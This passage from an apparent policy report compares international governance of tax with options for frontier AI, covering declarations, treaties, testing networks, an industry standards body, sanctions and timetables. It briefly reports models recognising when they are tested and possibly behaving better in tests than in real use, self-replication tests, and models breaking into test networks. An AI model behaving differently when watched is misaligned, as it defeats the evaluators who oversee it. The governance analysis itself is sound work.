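If the company in the example is American, the low-tax country can still collect the €10 million, but no other foreign country can. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, think this was better than losing the minimum tax. The outcome also shows that equal footing gives most members limited influence when a great power objects. Seven countries settled the main point, and the other 140 members agreed six months later.

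By then developing countries had already gone to the UN, where they have a large majority. Nigeria, speaking for the African Group, put forward the first resolution in December 2022 (IISD, *Summary report, 3–6 February 2025*, 2025). In 2023, 125 countries voted to create a UN tax convention, with EU countries among the opponents (Austaxpolicy, *125 countries vote for creating a UN tax convention*). The convention's terms of reference were adopted (Tax Journal, *UN tax framework convention terms of reference adopted*), and a General Assembly vote launched the negotiations (UN General Assembly, *Promotion of inclusive and effective international tax cooperation at the United Nations*, 2024).

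| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start work on a convention, November 2023 | 125 | 48 | 9 | Austaxpolicy |
| Terms of reference, August 2024 | 110 | 8 | 44 | Tax Journal |
| Launch negotiations, December 2024 | 119 | 9 | 43 | UN General Assembly |
| Require consensus in the negotiations (rejected), February 2025 | 42 | 98 | 10 | IISD |

The accounting firm EY (2025) lists the nine opponents in December 2024 as Argentina, Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU's members, which had previously opposed the convention, abstained.

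At the first meeting of the negotiating committee, in February 2025, the American delegation announced that it would oppose the outcome and walked out. The other delegations spent most of the four days debating how to take decisions. France, supported by several other European countries, wanted consensus. Ghana answered that this would keep developing countries "at the periphery", and the proposal lost. The committee must now try for consensus first. If that fails, it can decide most questions by a simple majority, but needs a two-thirds majority on the substance of a protocol (EY, 2025).

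Singapore warned that countries would not widely adopt tax rules decided by a simple majority. Japan dissociated itself from the decision and said it would reconsider whether to take part. Their concern is reasonable, because a country that loses the vote can decline to ratify. But under consensus, any country that benefits from the present rules could stop the talks. With majority voting, the UN will probably finish a text, but the home countries of the largest companies are somewhat less likely to accept it.

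The talks are on schedule so far. The United Nations planned nine sessions over three years, and by the fifth, in August 2026, negotiators had drafts of the convention and two protocols, one on taxing cross-border services and the other on tax disputes. The draft convention would create a regular conference of its parties, much as the climate treaties do, according to *Africa Fights for a Fair Share of Global Tax* (Fabricius, 2026). *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (Africa Confidential, 2026) reports that negotiators had begun to argue over individual lines but had not settled who may tax what or how much authority the OECD should keep.

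A revised draft came out on 16 November but left several of the most important questions open, according to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*. The sixth session opened in Nairobi on 30 November and runs until 10 December. The Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025) reported on 4 December that countries disagreed over the draft's request that they "explore" measures against harmful tax practices. Zambia, speaking for the African Group, wanted countries to "adopt" such measures, and Mexico, Switzerland, Belgium, Spain and Austria opposed the change.

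The wider membership has not yet produced a stronger text. Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) summarises the position of more than 100 campaign groups and trade unions. In September it criticised the draft for having no provisions to ensure compliance or deal with non-cooperative jurisdictions. It also found that both protocols relied heavily on the existing tax system, which the convention's supporters want to replace.

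Three more sessions will follow in 2027, and the final texts are due at the General Assembly that September. By then almost five years will have passed since the first resolution, and ratification will only be starting. The Inclusive Framework took less than two and a half years to go from its work programme of May 2019 to the 2021 agreement. The European countries will probably decide how much the convention achieves, because they are home to many multinationals and, unlike the United States, are still taking part.

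## What exists for frontier AI at the end of 2026

Governments have agreed on several texts about frontier AI, but they have not set up a standing body that writes minimum standards and evaluates its members against them, as the FATF does for money laundering. Most of the texts are soft law. The two treaties are a convention mainly about human rights and an agreement, signed in Shanghai in July 2026, to found a new organisation. Three American companies are planning a regulator of their own, and the United States and China have begun talks on AI.

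### Codes of conduct and joint testing

In October 2023 the G7 countries published a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. It is known as the Hiroshima code, after the city where G7 leaders started the work that May. Its 11 points include testing models before release, publishing what they can and cannot do, and protecting them from theft. More than 50 countries have since declared their support for the process that produced the code.

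The OECD added a reporting framework in February 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire on matters such as how they identify risks and who is responsible for managing them, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD does not grade the answers or check them against what the companies do. If a company writes that it tests its models for dangerous capabilities, readers can't tell whether the testing took two days or two months. Companies face no penalty for not reporting.

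At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies (later 20), including Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, made more specific promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to define the threshold at which a severe risk from a model would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risk below it. But each company sets its own threshold, decides for itself whether a model has crossed it, and can change it later, much as if every bank chose its own minimum capital ratio.

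Governments cooperate most closely on testing. In November 2024, ten founding members launched a network of AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that study and test advanced models. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

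The network has mainly produced joint tests, in which several institutes examine the same model and compare results. The institutes found that seemingly small choices in setting up a model could change its score. The Basel Committee found a similar problem when it asked 32 banks to estimate the risk of the same loans. Until testers agree on a method, a common limit on what a model may do would mean different things in different countries, so the joint tests are useful even though they are not binding.

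The network does not evaluate its members or certify models. National institutes generally test a company's model under a voluntary agreement, which the company could withdraw from.

### Two declarations in the autumn of 2026

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The text lists 22 signatories, who represent 20 countries and the European Commission; Finland's president and prime minister both signed (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Finnish announcement also gives 20 countries (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The Call stayed open for endorsement, and by the next day the number of countries had risen to 21 (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States, China, the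 UK, France, Japan and India had not signed.

The leaders addressed three groups:

- **Companies** should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.

- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and help countries in every region to get expertise and trusted evaluations.

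- **UN members** should build on what exists and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The request to companies is odd, because a company can't make testing mandatory for its competitors. Only governments can do that, and the signatories did not promise to. The request to UN members is the most ambitious, since it covers most of what the Basel Committee, the FATF and the IAEA do together. But the leaders asked UN members only to explore the idea, and left the legal form and the date open.

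Seven weeks later President Macron of France hosted a meeting, partly by video, that produced the Paris Declaration, also called the Paris Call. The list of signatories grew as the text circulated. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six national leaders and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on 10 November, lists nine leaders and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, while the Japanese company Sakana AI appears only on the Canadian list. The wording also differs slightly. The Dutch version and the French version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not.

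The two declarations have surprisingly few countries in common:

| Signed | Countries |
|---|---|
| Both | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway |
| Only the Call (list of 21 September) | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Only the Paris Declaration (list of 10 November) | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |

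At least 24 countries have therefore signed one or the other. Neither the United States nor China is on any of these lists, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in Paris, but Google and Meta did not, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Companies signed alongside governments, whereas at the Basel Committee and the FATF banks can lobby but make no promises. The companies' most concrete promise in Paris was to have a way to shut down their models, including during training and internal-only use. It covers operations "within their control", so it doesn't cover copies of open-weight models that other people download and run. Companies also promised to disclose known risks and support independent evaluation, but only where appropriate and consistent with existing arrangements.

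All the signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, though this requires nothing of a company where the authorities have neither set nor recognised a standard. The signatories committed to information sharing, incident reporting and early warning systems, and saw value in strengthening existing reporting arrangements. They left open whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

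CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration has no means of enforcement. The declaration also contains no shared limits on risk, makes no body responsible for the common framework, and sets no deadlines. The G7's 1989 declaration was informal too, but it created the FATF and gave it a job and a deadline. The 2026 signatories could still do something similar.

Earlier declarations included more of the key countries but had even less content. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with 26 other countries and the EU, at the first AI safety summit in November 2023. It recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but committed its signatories to little beyond further research and meetings.

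### Treaties on AI

The first binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe has 46 member countries and is separate from the EU. The EU, the UK and the United States signed the convention on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. A year after it opened, no signatory had ratified it.

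The convention mainly covers how public authorities use AI, for example in courts or welfare offices, so ratification would not make it a treaty on frontier AI. States must also address risks from private companies, but can choose how. The convention does not require states to apply it to activities that protect national security, and it largely exempts research and development. Each state must set up independent oversight at home and report to a conference of the parties. The convention provides no international inspectors and no penalties for states that fail to meet their obligations.

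China has gone further than anyone else in founding an organisation. Its premier proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, less than a year later, 29 countries signed the agreement establishing it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty. The founders include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, and the headquarters will be in Shanghai. The UN Secretary-General attended the ceremony.

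This was fast for a treaty, though states usually still have to ratify a treaty after signing it. The organisation's stated aims are broad: to promote cooperation and global governance, and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Such aims are easy to agree on quickly because they don't require anyone to test a model or let in an inspector. The organisation has not yet shown what it will produce.

The new body and the Western-led declarations need not be rivals. Kazakhstan has signed both the Shanghai agreement and the Call. But if each group writes its own standards, a company could face two sets of tests, or choose the easier one.

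### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies by resolution, without a new treaty. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals and review the evidence on AI without recommending policies. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to every UN member. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

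The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with 170 countries, and the panel presented its first assessment there. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), co-written with Costa Rica's technology minister, argues that the scientists and the diplomats are working separately. It calls for a formal way to bring the panel's evidence into the dialogue before the next round in May 2027, a common safety baseline that the UN would build from existing codes, and a trust fund to pay for poorer countries to take part.

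The dialogue has far more input legitimacy than the other arrangements, because most of the countries represented in Geneva have no seat in the G7 or the testing network. But the dialogue cannot adopt binding standards, and it does not check what governments or companies do.

The Security Council can bind every UN member, as it did in 2001 on terrorist financing. On 23 September 2026 it heard from scientists and company heads on frontier AI, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their requests. Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist and co-chair of the UN panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks.

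Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems for states to assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, asked for mandatory sharing of full records of what AI agents do. His company had suffered a cyberattack in July that involved an autonomous agent.

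The speakers' requests overlap a good deal, especially on incident reporting, where scientists, closed laboratories and an open-source company want roughly the same thing. But their agreement does not bind the council, where China, France, Russia, the UK and the United States can each veto a resolution.

### The EU's power over its own market

Unlike these arrangements, the EU's AI Act lets an outsider demand access to a model and fine its developer, though only within the EU. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating a model itself, restricting its sale, and imposing fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

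The Act is regional law, so it doesn't give other countries a say or a share of the information. It can still affect them, because a company that wants European customers has to comply wherever it is based, much as foreign banks operating in the United States have to follow US rules. The Act's main weakness is that its duties apply to models that companies put on the EU market, so a laboratory that uses a powerful model only for its own research may fall outside them.

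### A regulator run by the companies

In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set rules for AI, as PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports. The following month Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-governmental body that regulates American brokers, according to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). Hassabis expected companies to provide most of the new body's funding, since large-scale testing needs expensive staff and computing power.

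On 28 July, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", staff from competing laboratories asked for government help in building the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and Meta's chief scientist all signed, according to Fortune (2026). Hsiao (2026), in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*, reports more than 1,100 signatories and describes their goal as an international framework.

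Meanwhile, American officials were negotiating voluntary standards for releasing new models (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). In late July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator like FINRA. They did not reach an agreement. A draft executive order to create a body with federal oversight failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, and the companies carried on without it.

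The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported in September that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had been discussing a standards body. OpenAI confirmed this on 15 September. Within ten days the plan had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and a target date of late 2026 or early 2027. The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies had not said what enforcement powers it would have. As of early December, the authority has not been set up.

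The AI authority would be weaker than the comparison with FINRA suggests. American law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine its members or expel them, and an expelled broker can no longer do that business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. The AI authority would have neither compulsory membership nor a public supervisor unless a legislature added them, so a company that disliked a ruling could leave and keep selling its models.

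Competitors have attacked the plan on other grounds. The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, reports that Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies deciding who writes them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Bill Gates argued that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

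Gomez has a point, though he has a commercial interest. A test that costs $20 million is a small expense for Google and might keep a new competitor out of the market. The companies could also face challenges under competition law if they agreed among themselves to delay releases. A public body could set the same rule and arouse less suspicion, and could lower the cost for small firms.

The authority might nevertheless be useful before any government acts. It could start within months, its founders know more about testing frontier models than most regulators do, and a legislature could later make its standards compulsory. Its obvious gap as an international arrangement is that all three founders are American.

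### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, have made little use of the arrangements above and deal with each other directly. Their officials first met for formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a line of communication for AI incidents, as Axios (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could matter in an emergency. If an AI agent from one country broke into a power company in the other, the second government would want to know quickly whether someone had ordered the attack or the developer had lost control of the agent.

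A line of communication works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon. An AI channel will also need an agreed definition of an incident and a deadline for reporting one, or each side will tend to use it only to complain.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account was that AI should always remain under human control (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement (Voice of America, 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control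 of military SI*).

It is hard to hold either government to an oral commitment that only one side has described, because each can later give a different account of it and third countries have nothing to cite. The talks are still probably the most important existing arrangement, because of who takes part, and the least developed in content.

Other governments have put their bilateral cooperation in writing without making it legally binding. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) promises closer work between British and Norwegian testers. Like the FATF's mandate, it states that it creates no legal rights or obligations. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20. The G20 includes the United States and China, and has given work to the Basel Committee and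 the FATF before.

### What nobody does yet

There is no peer evaluation of governments. If a country that hosts a frontier developer signs a declaration, no other government will examine whether that country's officials test the developer's models or act on what they find. Evaluators would first need an agreed standard to evaluate against, and the common framework promised in Paris has not yet been delivered.

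Incident reporting is more developed. The OECD tracks AI incidents, mostly through press reports, and several governments have asked for a shared system. But there was no international body to which Hugging Face could report the July attack, or which could warn other companies that the same kind of agent might attack them.

The table lists the main functions an international arrangement for frontier AI could perform. Only the first two clearly have anyone working on them worldwide or across several regions.

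| Function | Who comes closest | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Review the scientific evidence | UN scientific panel | A formal route from the panel to the negotiators |
| Develop common testing methods | International testing network | China, and any duty to use the methods |
| Set minimum standards with shared limits on risk | G7 code, Seoul commitments, EU law in its own market | An agreed international standard |
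| Check whether governments enforce the standards | Nobody | Everything, including a standard to check against |
| Verify developers' claims through a right of access | The European Commission, for models on the EU market | Any international right of access |
| Collect and pass on reports of serious incidents | OECD press tracking, US–China channel | A shared definition, a duty to report and a body to receive reports |
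| Convene states when a model crosses a dangerous threshold | Nobody, though the Call asks for it | Agreed thresholds and someone to call the meeting |
| Penalise a developer that breaks the rules | The European Commission, in its own market | A penalty that applies in the United States and China |
| Penalise a government that does not enforce them | Nobody | A list, a market restriction or some other cost |

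## Designing a body for frontier AI

Bodies in other fields already perform most of the functions that frontier AI lacks, so people who propose new AI institutions usually copy one of them. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, collects 49 proposals. The proposals relevant to the choice of legal form copy the FATF's informal standards, ICAO's audits of states or the IAEA's inspections, and some combine parts of each.

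### The proposals

**Informal bodies.** In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, the newest proposal of this kind, Komaitis (2026) supports the testing and incident reporting in the September Call but has doubts about a new global institution. He proposes a network modelled on the internet, where separate organisations write technical standards and manage addresses, and common protocols connect their work. His main worry is that few public bodies can test a frontier model, so governments depend on companies for the evidence needed to regulate those companies. A network would build testing expertise in many places. It is less clear who in the network would tell a government that its supervision was poor. Internet bodies mostly coordinate people who want their systems to connect, whereas an AI developer may gain by skipping a test.

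The American standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed in July would also need no treaty. Developers would submit models for review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of deployment in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations expects allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards.

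Shankar, in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, makes the most direct case for copying the FATF. Shankar proposes that the G7's Hiroshima process grow as the FATF did, from a G7 project into a body that includes China. National AI safety institutes would act like financial intelligence units, which analyse reports of suspicious payments. Shankar accepts that the FATF's grey and black lists do not transfer easily to AI.

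In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries, much as ICAO audits aviation authorities. A country would pass if its own regulator held developers to minimum standards. Members would refuse to import goods that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling them advanced chips. The organisation would need no inspectors inside companies, and countries would have a commercial reason to comply. But the import ban would be hard to enforce now that so many firms use AI. The proposal also covers only civilian AI.

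**Inspectorates.** Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, draw lessons for AI from five security agreements, including the one behind the IAEA. The most ambitious text, meant to prevent superintelligence, is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft includes numerical limits, but its annotations suggest leaving them out of the final treaty, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspection to the IAEA and each country.

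*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* is more pessimistic and says that some verification problems may have no technical solution. It suggests reconsidering an international monopoly on advanced AI, which would need less intrusive monitoring but could require states to give up some sovereignty. However, governments that won't admit inspectors seem unlikely to hand the technology over to an international body.

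Some proposals mix features of informal bodies and treaties. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, expect little progress before a crisis. They want governments to prepare treaty texts and agree on red lines in advance, and to give AI safety institutes formal powers to respond. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a conditional treaty, under which countries would pause AI development if the institutes judged AI's risks unacceptable (explained in Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*). Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, prefer a framework convention with a wide scope but specific duties only where states already agree.

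### What became of two earlier proposals

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues described four possible institutions: a scientific commission, a governance organisation, a partnership to spread access to AI, and a joint project for safety research. They named ICAO, the IAEA and the FATF as precedents for the governance organisation, but doubted that its standards could keep up with the technology or that countries would have enough reason to join.

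Three years later, the UN's scientific panel does much of the work proposed for the commission, and the testing network does a small part of the proposed joint research. Governments have not founded the proposed governance organisation.

Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, compared three possible groups of standard-setters:

| Members | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise |
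|---|---|---|---|
| The signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, mostly US allies | High | Low | High |
| The United States and China, perhaps with those signatories | Medium | Medium | High |
| The countries on ISO's AI committee | Low | High | Low |

Fort thought the groups could work in parallel. The Seoul group would be well suited to work on safety thresholds, and the United States and China could start with plans for responding to incidents. ISO typically revises a standard every five years, which is too slow for most rules on frontier AI.

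The American and Chinese governments have since announced a channel for AI incidents, which is close to what Fort suggested for them. The Seoul group has done less well than one would expect from its score for responsiveness. Its institutes have run joint tests, but after two years they have no common threshold. Fort had warned that most of them would need a wider mandate to set standards. A small group of allies can evidently still be slow if nobody has told it to produce a standard.

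### Does the financial analogy hold?

The Basel and FATF standards cover thousands of banks and more than 200 jurisdictions. Frontier AI has perhaps a dozen developers, most of them in the United States and China. The small number makes developers easier to check, but it weakens peer evaluation, in which countries normally take turns evaluating one another. In an AI body with six host countries (those with a frontier developer), officials from all the other members would evaluate how the hosts carry out duties that the officials' own governments never have to perform. The United States and China may not accept those evaluations.

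The number of host countries could grow as training costs fall. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in four years. It could still do harm, even though better models would exist by then.

A bigger problem is that AI has no equivalent of the 8% capital ratio. Suppose a standard prohibited the release of any model that broke into a test network in more than 10% of attempts. One tester might stop each attempt after an hour and report 5%, while another might let the same model work for a day and report 40%.

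*Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) gives examples of conflicting or unreliable test results. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai found that models from Meta and Alibaba could replicate themselves, which the researchers treated as a red line. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had crossed it. In May 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take experts about 17 hours, but warned that its tests were unreliable above 16 hours. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave better in tests than in real use.

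Companies can move their own limits too. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that a new model met its threshold for chemical and biological weapons on "a very literal reading", although it did not think the model posed the risk the threshold was meant to capture. The company rewrote the threshold in May. The EU's AI Act uses training compute as a proxy for capability, and presumes that a general-purpose model is highly capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

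An AI body should therefore start with rules about conduct, like the FATF's. It could require developers to test for listed dangers, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents, and require governments to employ people who can check compliance. Numerical limits could follow once testers get the same result from the same model.

Banks also differ from AI developers in when they become dangerous. A bank mostly endangers others once it has taken their money, and by then a supervisor can examine its books. An AI developer can use a powerful model internally for months before it sells anything. On 6 October 2026, for example, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had produced. Bello cites a warning by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors that systems that automate AI research will first be used inside companies, where outsiders may not notice.

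Rules that apply only on release, including a 30-day review, would miss this stage. The duties should begin during training, or at the latest when staff start to use the model for research. National law often doesn't cover this period. China's 2023 rules exempt unreleased systems, although the first draft covered them. In 2025 the United States revoked an order that required developers to report very large training runs.

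Rivalry between the United States and China is the hardest difference to design around. Both belong to the FATF, which shows that rivals can share an informal body, but neither expects a military advantage from money laundering, as it might from frontier AI. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

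In March 2026 Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that the United States had no incentive to bind its industry internationally, and that China could not accept outside access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. American attitudes may have softened since. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in September Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed Dario Amodei's call to slow development until oversight catches up, but did not help work out the details. The two governments have also started to talk, but China has given no public sign that it would let foreigners examine its companies' models.

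### What could replace market access

For AI, governments have several possible substitutes for the market access that bank regulators can refuse:

| Sanction | Who could impose it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Banning sales of a developer's models | Any large market, such as the EU | Does not stop internal use or copies of open-weight models |
| Withholding advanced chips and chip-making equipment | Mainly the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | China already faces such controls and is building its own supply |
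| Withholding cloud computing | Mainly the United States | Matters little to a developer with its own data centres |
| Cutting a country off from foreign models | The developers' home governments | Mostly hurts users in countries with no frontier developer |

Shankar suggests limiting access to advanced models or cloud services in countries that use AI in risky ways, but thinks the G7 would first have to align its own policies. A government can cut off access quickly. In June 2026 the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Users lost access regardless of what their own governments had done.

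These sanctions would put the most pressure on the countries that matter least for frontier AI. China could retaliate or rely on its own suppliers. The United States controls most of the sanctions, so they can't be used against it. The main exception is a ban on sales in Europe and other large markets.

An American developer that earned $12 billion a year in the body's member countries would lose $1 billion from a one-month sales ban, far more than any test would cost. If its managers think a month's delay would let a rival overtake them for good, they may accept the loss and keep using the model internally. A sales ban is therefore probably strong enough to make developers test and report, but not to make them stop using a model.

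### A timetable

Suppose an informal body for AI had existed in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network run by the UK AI Security Institute. Its members decide to write a standard on models' hacking abilities. They meet every February, June and October, like the FATF, and consult for 90 days, like the Basel Committee.

| Step | Fast case | Slower case |
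|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 2 months, to June 2026 | 6 months, to October 2026 |
| Consultation | 3 months, to September 2026 | 3 months, to January 2027 |
| Revision and wait for a meeting | 1 month, to October 2026 | 5 months, to June 2027 |
| Domestic implementation | 12 months, to October 2027 | 36 months, to June 2030 |
| Total | 18 months | 50 months |

The fast case is optimistic, because it assumes that no member seriously objects and that every country can implement the standard within a year.

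On 1 December 2026 the UK institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access. Even so, models had gone from first beating the small network to reliably beating the hardest one in less than eight months. In the fast case, the members would have adopted their standard about a month before the institute's report, but it would not apply for another ten months. In the slower case, they would still be collecting comments on the first draft.

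Dropping the consultation would save only three months, because domestic implementation takes most of the time. Members could save more time by giving their national authorities standing powers to apply the body's technical rules as they change. The standard would contain lasting duties, such as testing whether models can attack networks, and an annex would list the current tests. A technical group could update the annex every few weeks, and each update would take effect after 30 days unless, say, a third of the members objected. This procedure, known as tacit acceptance, would work without a treaty wherever national law allows it.

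A six-year evaluation cycle would be even less suitable, because it is nine times as long as the eight months between the two results. Canada's last FATF evaluation took 14 months. A similar review that began in April 2026 would end in June 2027, and by then its findings on how well officials could test models would already be out of date.

But an AI body could evaluate countries much more often, because few have frontier developers. With six host countries, it could evaluate each one every year and still discuss no more reports than the FATF does.

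Developers' models would need testing even more often. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that a one-time certificate doesn't work for a system that keeps changing. National institutes should therefore test a model during training, before its developer's staff use it widely, before release, and again after major changes. Once a year, peers from other countries would check which models an institute had tested, how soon, and what it did about the results.

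### Which legal form each function needs

The signatories of the September Call want an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. By late October, the signatories came from 29 countries and the European Commission.

Setting standards doesn't require a treaty, as the Basel Committee and the FATF have shown. A treaty would make the standards binding, but much of the delay would remain because countries would usually still have to change their own laws.

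Verification abroad requires legal permission, since foreign officials have no right to enter a data centre or demand a company's records. National law could grant it, for example if the US Congress required American developers to admit testers nominated by the international body. A contract could also grant it, if a government bought a model only on condition that foreign institutes could test it. Much of the testing can be done remotely if the developer gives testers access to the model with the safeguards off. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, each company currently decides whether to allow this, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement.

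A later government can repeal such a law, and a company can let a contract expire. Allies may accept that risk, but the United States and China would hardly rely on each other's laws to guarantee access. Rivals need a treaty to secure a lasting right of access. They might agree to one more easily if inspectors ran their tests on the developer's machines and could not copy the model.

Convening states is legally the simplest of the three functions. The FATF called an extraordinary meeting in 2001 without a treaty. Knowing when to call one is harder because, as Bello points out, states can't act together on a threshold until they have defined it and know that a model has crossed it. Members could start with a crude rule. An institute that found a listed capability would tell the others within three days, and if a second institute confirmed the finding, members would meet within a week. The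 meeting could order a pause only if a treaty or national laws made its decisions binding.

### A staged design

These answers suggest starting informally and using a treaty only for what requires one. The dates below are ambitious but not impossible.

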